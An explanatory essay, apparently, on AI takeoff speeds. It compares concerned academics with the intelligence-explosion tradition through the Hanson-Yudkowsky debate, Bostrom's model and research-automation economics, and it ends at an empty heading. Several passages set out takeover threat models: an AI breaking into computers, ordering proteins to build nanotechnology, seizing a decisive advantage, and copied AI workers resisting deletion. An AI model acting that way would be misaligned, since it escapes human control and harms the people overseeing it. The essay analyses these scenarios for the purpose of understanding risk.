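# How fast do Hinton, Bengio, Russell and other concerned academics expect AI to advance, compared with the intelligence-explosion tradition?

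## Four separate questions about how fast AI will advance

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person can. A superintelligence is a system far beyond that level. Some scientists and writers fear that humans could lose control of such systems, with results as bad as extinction. Even those who share this fear have long disagreed about how fast AI will advance, in part because people use "fast" to answer four different questions: how soon AI will match humans, how long it will then take to far surpass them, whether progress will come in a sudden jump, and whether AI systems will do the research that drives it. Someone can expect AI to be fast in any one of these senses and slow in the others.

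### Who is disagreeing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, made the most detailed early case for worry, along with other writers around two institutions he helped start: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research non-profit, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Many of them call themselves rationalists, hence the label "rationalist writers". Their closest academic ally was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The group's central idea, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, was that a machine able to improve itself might do so explosively. MIRI billed Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "recursive self-improvement" when it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), his long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson.

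The scientists compared here with the intelligence-explosion tradition came from university computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, did much of the founding work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and has since turned to research on AI safety. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and was warning about loss of control years before Hinton and Bengio did. Many other professors, called the academic signatories here, have signed public statements about catastrophe or extinction from AI.

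"Outside researchers" here means scientists who voice concern about AI catastrophe and who made their careers outside rationalist organisations and effective altruism, the allied philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. They may still have read the rationalists.

### Definitions

A *timeline* is the length of time until AI reaches a stated level, such as matching humans at most cognitive work. The *Q1 2026 timelines update*, a post by forecasters who estimate timelines and takeoff separately, includes as one milestone the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A forecaster using that milestone may well give an earlier date than one waiting for a machine that can also run a hospital, even if the two agree on everything.

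*Takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speeds, which concern what happens after that. A *hard takeoff* lasts hours to months, which is too short for governments and other institutions to respond.

A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a test score has been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is about ten years of progress at once. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, excludes cases where a quantity merely rises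 from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as an infinitely large discontinuity. The word is also used more loosely for a change that makes life afterwards unlike life before, which even a perfectly predictable trend could produce. The philosopher David Thorstad uses it this way when he lays out the hypothesis of a technological "singularity", whose end point is a fundamental discontinuity in human history.

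*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. It comes in degrees. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes that OpenAI's coding system Codex does one per cent of the work of creating a new AI. A more advanced system might do five per cent, or fifty, and an AGI could by definition do all of it.

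An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for a time. News coverage tends to treat the two as the same thing. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) introduces Good's "intelligence explosion", then calls it recursive self-improvement and says it may already be underway, since developers have used AI in AI design for years. But AI can help to build AI without causing an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some participants saw the present use of AI in AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop, and others saw something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The report describes one model that ends in an explosion and three that do not. In the first of these three, AI takes over more and more of the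 research, but each round of work yields too little to sustain the next, so capabilities level off. In the second, some step that AI cannot do holds up all the others. In the third, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only humans can yet do, though research could still go very quickly with people central to it.

### Two invented worlds

When AI reaches human level (the timeline) is a separate question from how quickly it then becomes vastly superior to humans (the takeoff). If AI reached human level in 2060 and became vastly superior three weeks later, the timeline would be long and the takeoff hard. A government would have decades to prepare but almost no time to react. If AI instead reached human level in 2030 and took ten years to become vastly superior, the timeline would be short and the takeoff gradual, yet superintelligence would arrive twenty years earlier. A government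 would have hardly any time to prepare, but it would then have ten years to watch the technology and correct bad laws.

Observers usually place the early rationalist writers in the 2060 world and the outside researchers in the 2030 world, mostly because takeoff lasts three weeks in the first and ten years in the second. But someone can expect a three-week takeoff without believing in 2060 or any other late date.

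The two dates and the two durations leave the other questions open. A three-week takeoff, for example, need not break from the trend. Capability in the 2060 world could keep doubling, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If the first doubling past human level takes ten and a half days, the next takes just over five days and the one after that less than three, and however many follow, they all fit inside three weeks. Going backwards from human level, the doublings took 21 days, then 42, then 84. The eighth one back began in about 2045 and took more than seven years. This curve has no jumps, and a forecaster who had noticed the halving could have predicted the month of the takeoff.

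Whether progress "breaks from trend" depends partly on which trend one draws. A forecaster who had assumed a constant doubling time would have been astonished when it changed, and might well have reported a discontinuity. The catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* makes this point with the industrial revolution: technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have given the wrong answer for the nineteenth.

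The 2030 world could also contain a large discontinuity. A new training method might bring AI to human level ten years ahead of trend, after which shortages of chips and electricity spread the remaining progress over a decade. AI might do most AI research throughout that decade, while the problems get harder about as quickly as the AI researchers improve. Recursive self-improvement would then follow the jump without producing an intelligence explosion.

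A hard takeoff also does not require AI to do the research. According to the same catalogue, Yudkowsky proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism and later suggested that it was not necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* gives an example. Suppose that superintelligence needs about 10^34 arithmetic operations and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33. Both systems may be a long way off because they need so much computing, but the first figure is only about three times the second, and developers who are scaling up quickly could close that gap in a year. The timeline would then be long, but the takeoff would be short and smooth, driven by buying more computing power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect technology as a whole to make something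 like a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully stand in for human researchers, even if no software feedback loop ever starts.

The four questions are therefore logically independent, but their answers may be linked in practice, and some people think they are. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI set out timelines and takeoff speeds as a two-by-two matrix and said that many of its staff thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. One reason it gave was that if AGI comes soon, there will be less unused computing power for it to exploit, so takeoff will be slower. The LessWrong post on "slow takeoff" suggests a different link. If takeoff is smooth, AI becomes useful for AI research early, and takeoff may finish sooner than it would have with a late, sharp jump. Both are empirical arguments, so someone can reject either without misunderstanding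 the terms.

Everyday discussion seldom separates these questions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, notes that talk of an explosion within a handful of years has spread beyond the AI companies, and cites Hinton and Bengio, who both expect superintelligence in as little as five years. But a date for superintelligence combines the time until human-level AI (the timeline) with the time from there to superintelligence (the takeoff). If human-level AI has not yet arrived and superintelligence is five years away, takeoff can last at most five years, but it could last three weeks or four years, with or without an explosion. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this distinction later in the article, where AI gradually overtaking humans, one ability after another, does not count as an explosion.

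### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The 2030 world's ten-year takeoff is moderate on that scale.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a different test, which AI Impacts presents alongside Bostrom's. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. So even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes the fastest economic growth in history, followed by even faster growth. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI that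 is "merely very powerful" and AI that is "incredibly powerful", but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the definition does not specify how long the gap must be, and that progress can count as continuous even when the gap is short.

In a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff over a different period from Bostrom's. Davidson's period starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Bostrom starts measuring at roughly that end point, so their takeoff lengths can't be compared directly. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on Davidson's work, a "slow" takeoff lasts only about three years.

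Hanson is perhaps the oddest case, because he argued that machine intelligence could have the world economy doubling on a timescale of months, yet people have called his position "slow" ever since he criticized hard takeoff in his debate with Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether one project would race ahead of everyone else.

The phrase "slow takeoff" has confused readers. The LessWrong post says its writer long thought it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time, when many people who used it meant a smooth one. It warns that policymakers will take the phrase as a promise of long timelines. A commenter adds that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter sensibly recommends naming a starting point and an end point and saying how long it will take to get from one to the other. A takeoff can also change pace. OpenAI wrote that it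 expects the final stages to go quickly even if the transition starts slowly.

### What the outside researchers' concern rests on

Does the concern of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the academic signatories depend on AI arriving soon, on a sudden jump in what AI can do, or on neither?

If the outside researchers' concern rests on short timelines, it should weaken whenever progress stalls and the expected date moves back. If it depends on a sudden jump in capability, it shares one of the most disputed premises in the rationalist case, and a good argument for smooth progress would count against both groups. Or they might still worry about a superintelligence that took thirty years to arrive by ordinary steps, if nobody had learned to control it by then. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's existence with or without rapid self-improvement, although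 an intelligence explosion would make matters worse by overtaking safeguards that might have held in a slower transition.

The answer also affects a common argument for taking AI risk seriously, that eminent scientists with no stake in the rationalist movement independently came to the same conclusion. "The same conclusion" might mean only that AI could be catastrophic, or it might mean that AI will go from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks. A scientist can believe the first without believing the second.

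## The case for a rapid intelligence explosion in rationalist writing

### Good's argument

The worry that machines might overtake people quickly is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's former colleague I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and published the best-known version in 1965.

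*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

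Good's premises leave open how long any of this takes and even whether it goes very far. If each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines improve forever and the total gain never reaches twice the first improvement. Or if each generation is ten per cent better and takes twenty years to build, ability takes about 145 years to double. The case for a *rapid* explosion therefore needs further premises about the size of the improvements and the time between them, and most of the later rationalist writing is an attempt to supply them.

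Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is closer to the systems Hinton and Bengio worked on than to the self-rewriting program code that Yudkowsky later had in mind. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also begin with Good's argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but they treat an intelligence explosion as a potential catastrophe and give reducing that risk as the aim of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

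### Improving the designer

Hanson opened the exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky by imagining UberTool, a company that makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most other industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if nobody should expect UberTool to do so.

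Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He answered that Engelbart's team improved its tools but not the brains using them. He saw the same division throughout history. Cats do not redesign the natural selection that designed them, and people invented science with brains that had the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code, he argued, would be improving the designer, and each improvement would help produce the next.

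Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year yields $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner can reinvest it at the same rate, the gain is about $1,645. In the first case the return grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. In the second, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used the equation to explain why he would not extrapolate from past growth, which lacked this particular feedback loop. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such an equation.

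A self-improvement loop can also stop. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once and then has nothing left to improve. An early AI program called Eurisko revised its own problem-solving rules, including some of the rules for revising rules, and then stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either "flatline" or "FOOM". He thought anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

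The durations associated with this view come partly from other people's summaries. Hanson paraphrased the argument as a single computer going "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), reading the debate, put the time at "perhaps weeks or even hours". Yudkowsky said that Hanson had described one major entry in a "bestiary" of possible paths, and that he himself would stick to qualitative predictions. He plainly expected a very fast transition, but he never derived a number of days.

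### The reasons for speed, and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. Evolution also did not take much longer over the later steps towards the human brain than over the earlier ones. Yudkowsky argued that if a blind search could keep finding worthwhile improvements all the way up to the human brain, an intelligent designer should not expect sharply diminishing returns at that point. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the published volume, notes that Yudkowsky regarded the chimpanzee comparison as only suggestive.

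Hanson had a different explanation of why chimpanzees fell so far behind. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when our ancestors evolved a better brain, chimpanzees could not copy it. Within the human species, innovations have spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest, which has limited how far any inventor could pull ahead. Hanson asked what would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a person cannot install an improved cortical algorithm, and that AI systems with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned because their internal concepts would amount to different languages. This is a good reason to expect a gap between AIs and people, but a weaker reason to expect one between the leading AI and its competitors, because engineers can copy a rival's method without copying the contents of its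 memory.

Yudkowsky also gave hardware as a reason to expect a rapid explosion. Hominid brains took around five million years to grow about fivefold, but he suggested that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into poorly defended ones on the internet. It could then use all that extra computing power for every later improvement. Hanson most strongly challenged the step from thinking to physical power. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to start building its own microscopic factories. Hanson replied that a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order some proteins by mail would have to be intelligent enough to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

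The third reason was serial speed, meaning how fast a system can take one step after another. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion cycles in the same time. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallelism only makes up for this slowness, and that a well-designed AI on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person even with less total computing power. Hanson answered that economists already had ways to model this. Their simplest models combine the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought into one quantity of labour, and he had modelled an economy of machine minds that people could copy or speed up. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people cannot achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years, and that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He seems right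 that speed and numbers are not interchangeable. But a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its experiments, so its progress may depend on laboratories and suppliers that work no faster than before.

The two sides started closer together on copying. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned human brains, which owners could duplicate cheaply, with rapid and enormous effects on work and wages. He expected many firms to produce them, but Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, argued that cheap copying might still concentrate power. His argument does not require any copy to be cleverer than a human. A data centre might run millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, until a new programming language makes copies of Bob a better buy. The owner would then want to delete the Alices, and they would know it. If they resisted, the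 owner could lose control. If owners could make populations obedient enough to accept deletion, one owner could use an equally obedient population to take over the world.

All these exchanges involved an underlying dispute about method. Hanson held that feedback loops were nothing new. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, yet neither had let a single group take over the world. In his data, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a broadly similar amount, and he preferred to apply ideas that economists had tested on such cases. Yudkowsky replied that those tests had all involved human brains, and that this was the one thing about to change. The historical record cannot show who was right, because it includes no machine that redesigns itself.

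### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in terms of returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, and the question is how much better it can then think for the amount of thinking it invested.

He introduced the idea using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, a burst of 100 neutrons leads to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in all. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth generation after the burst contains nearly 12,000. Adding a little more uranium can raise k smoothly from just below 1 to just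 above it.

Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on k. A better algorithm can start working as soon as an AI installs it, whereas a better chip may need a new factory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* focuses on this generation time and argues that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply.

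Yudkowsky then described an "intelligence fizzle", which might result if an AI's equivalent of k is well below one. If improvement grows only with the base-ten logarithm of effort, an AI that puts in a million units of work gets back six units of improvement. Adding those six units to its original effort raises its return from 6 to about 6.000003, and further rounds add even less. AI may still reach human level in such a world, but it never becomes worth using in place of most skilled workers.

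If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this view, the world economy already grows by reinvesting its discoveries, and no single AI contributes much compared with seven billion people. As AI becomes cheaper, it does more of the work, and growth gradually speeds up until the economy doubles perhaps every month to every year. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

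An "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above one on short timescales. In this scenario, the first AI to reach that level rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing power, and keeps improving without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the quick gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use them to start building its own nanotechnology. The argument is that people have never been able to reinvest the rewards of agriculture, science or computing in larger or faster brains. This is a reason to expect AI's growth curve to be steeper than the human one, but it does not establish how steep, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He argued for a fast takeoff without committing to a short or long timeline, and listed the date of an intelligence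 explosion among the things people probably cannot know.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled the speed of a takeoff, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises, as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further with that effort.

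Once the system does most of its own design work, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance grows in the same proportion, the two cancel out and intelligence rises at a constant rate. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the invented 2060 world, until the system reaches a physical limit.

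Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades or centuries improbable. He argued that design effort could jump once the system contributed more to its own improvement than outsiders did, and that recalcitrance might be low at the same moment if plenty of unused hardware was available. Both changes would speed up the takeoff. But nobody can measure recalcitrance for a kind of system that does not exist yet, and the formula will fit any speed if one chooses the recalcitrance afterwards. Still, the formula is a clearer guide to what researchers should try to measure than anything in the 2008 debate.

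### What speed added to the danger

Yudkowsky wrote that a fast takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Speed mattered because it removed the usual ways of recovering from a mistake about those goals.

A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would go through a ten-year takeoff almost side by side with it, but would finish a three-week takeoff before the rival began. Bostrom called a lead large enough to allow complete control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage", and he thought a fast takeoff made it much more likely that a single project would gain one. Hanson's objection about leaks applies here too. In the debate he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including how much information escapes and how far success depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but focused mostly on a factor he added,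 "recursivity", which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

A decisive lead also meant that the first attempt at alignment had to succeed. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they cannot correct a system that has become more powerful than they are and resists correction. Yudkowsky therefore dismissed the ordinary route to AI, in which programmers find tricks that work without fully understanding them, and called it the major nightmare scenario. He could see a safe result only if the programmers understood intelligence so well that the AI could prove its own changes harmless before making them, even though this checking would slow it down.

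On this view, there would also be little warning. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until one pull after which it kept rising. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have predicted another plateau. Fermi predicted correctly because he understood the physics, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands minds that well. If he was right, the last AI before a takeoff might look no more alarming than the ones before it. This inference depends on there being a threshold as well as on speed. If a short takeoff followed a steadily accelerating trend, people watching that trend could have years of warning.

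### Disagreement inside the camp

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed from the start, when they were writing on the same blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their debate as iconic among transhumanists, like the Lincoln–Douglas debates. It adds that Hanson's case lost some relevance after machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, and that Paul Christiano has since taken up "the gradualist torch".

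Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, therefore, someone will have built one that is nearly as good, and it will already have transformed the economy and the balance of military power. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts quotes him as also requiring an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that AI has already made very strange, and where people are presumably worried. This undercuts the claim that no warning comes first, but it does not mean the change would be slow. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. The essay compares such progress to the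 face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous but not safe to ski down.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the post, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay roughly on trend until the world abruptly ended. He thought institutions pull growth back to its usual path, and gave the example of rich countries that did not rush to build more Covid vaccine factories once they had secured their own doses. An AI that made its own nanotechnology could bypass those institutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano's test would probably still work in that case, if someone could put a dollar value on what the AIs built after killing everyone. The two forecasts are hard to tell apart in advance because both men expect ordinary growth at first, Yudkowsky until the world ends and Christiano until takeoff begins. A four-year doubling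 of output would be strong evidence for Christiano's forecast, but its absence so far is little evidence for either.

AI's development has counted against parts of the 2008 picture. In the debate, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers with only partial insight might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, without the AI doing much to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He also made a stricter prediction, that an AI could not keep rising smoothly from very clever human to mildly superhuman without gaining insight into its own workings and exploding in ability. Into the early 2020s, language models developed largely in the way he had thought unlikely, with people supplying the chips, the data and most of the ideas. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalised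 much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He did not expect a gentler future as a result, because he reasoned that if progress had once gone faster than he argued, an explosion might also begin at a lower level of ability than he could argue for with confidence.

### What the 2025 book requires

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters little whether this happens quickly or slowly. They consider it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed,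 but they no longer treat this as a premise of their argument for expecting extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares still compare humans with chimpanzees, but they draw a more modest conclusion. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, they write, yet a vast difference in ability opened up, so AI may have thresholds of its own, and nobody knows where these lie. They add that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion adjustable parameters to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, whereas a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This growth weakens the comparison as much as it supports it. It amounts to more than five successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and no intelligence explosion followed. Size alone is evidently not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they suggest that AI might need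 a new architecture and another decade of research.

The possibility of rapid progress now supports the case for urgency. It took hominids millions of years to get halfway to the moon, in the authors' phrase, and two days to complete the journey. If AI might make its final advances as abruptly, governments cannot safely wait to act until it is slightly better than people at everything. A reader could accept this claim about when to intervene while thinking a hard takeoff fairly improbable.

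A review in Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Takeoff speed affects what happens in that period, even if it makes no difference to what a misaligned superintelligence would eventually do. If progress were gradual, researchers would have more time to study systems that are already capable enough to learn from but still weak enough to correct.

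## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Bostrom's ratio depended on recalcitrance, which nobody could measure. Economists who study research partly get around this kind of problem by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort going into it has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this method to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which they define to include training methods and data as well as code. If progress kept accelerating anyway, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

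### The returns parameter

In Eth and Davidson's toy example, AI systems write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the number of systems only doubles. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total.

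The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software efficiency, S, therefore grows in proportion to R^r, where R is all the research done so far. If r = 1.2, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for S to double. The next doubling needs the same factor, but R is now 1.78 times as large, so it takes 1.78 times as much new research. Twice as much AI labour is available to do that research, because the software is twice as efficient. The second doubling therefore takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, times as long as the first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

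The following figures assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain | Sum of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 53 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years | about 110 months |
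| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years | about 41 months |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration can be gradual. At r = 1.2, software has to become 64 times as efficient before its doubling time falls from twelve months to six, and that takes more than four and a half years. In the invented 2060 world, each doubling took half as long as the one before. The formula approaches that halving only as r goes to infinity, when each doubling needs no more research than the last.

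The starting speed matters as much as r does. If the first doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12, the whole series at r = 1.2 takes 11 months instead of 110. A fizzle that starts fast can stay ahead of an explosion that starts slowly for years. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of twelve months, the same improvement takes four years, and the explosion doesn't overtake the fizzle for more than six. Eth and Davidson think a fast start is realistic. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months, and they guess that full automation, which might add the equivalent of millions of top researchers, would cut this to a month or two.

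The formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 110 months at r = 1.2 and within 41 months at r = 2, which is physically impossible. Real limits would end the doublings sooner, and what people would experience depends heavily on where those limits lie. If software had room for only ten more doublings, the explosion at r = 1.2 would stop after 75 months, and the tenth doubling, the fastest, would take more than four months. At r = 2, the tenth doubling would take sixteen days.

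### What r might be

Estimating r requires records of both efficiency and research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and got a median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson add a cruder comparison. Algorithms of all kinds have improved by a median of 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the supply of American programmers grew by about 7 per cent, which would make r about 4. They adjust upwards because several kinds of software improvement multiply together and because efficiency figures don't count entirely new abilities. Their best guess is between 1 and 4.

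They discuss at length a serious weakness in that guess. The records come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments, and each increase in scale may have given them easy new ideas that nobody could have tested before. If the number of chips stayed fixed, much of the software progress might stop.

However, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a huge AI workforce could catch bugs before an experiment began and stop it as soon as the result was clear. On balance, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2.

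Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a separate estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden that puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two ends of that range imply very different speeds. If the first doubling takes 1.2 months, then at r = 0.4 software improves eightfold in about fourteen months and needs more than two years for the next doubling. At r = 3.6, the whole series of doublings takes three months.

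Training time is a further obstacle. Developers often spend months training a frontier model, and a better design is of little use until they have trained a model with it. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became thirty times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still train a system ten times as large. On this view, retraining delays an explosion but doesn't prevent one, as long as each round is somewhat shorter than the last.

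Eth and Davidson extrapolate from ordinary improvements to a possible explosion, with no discontinuity required. They also find that short timelines would make a software explosion more likely. The value of r has to fall towards zero as software nears its limits, and the sooner AI can do all the research, the more room for improvement is probably left. OpenAI's point about spare hardware had the opposite implication, favouring a slow takeoff if AGI came early. Both effects could be real, since one concerns chips and the other software.

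### Slower explosions

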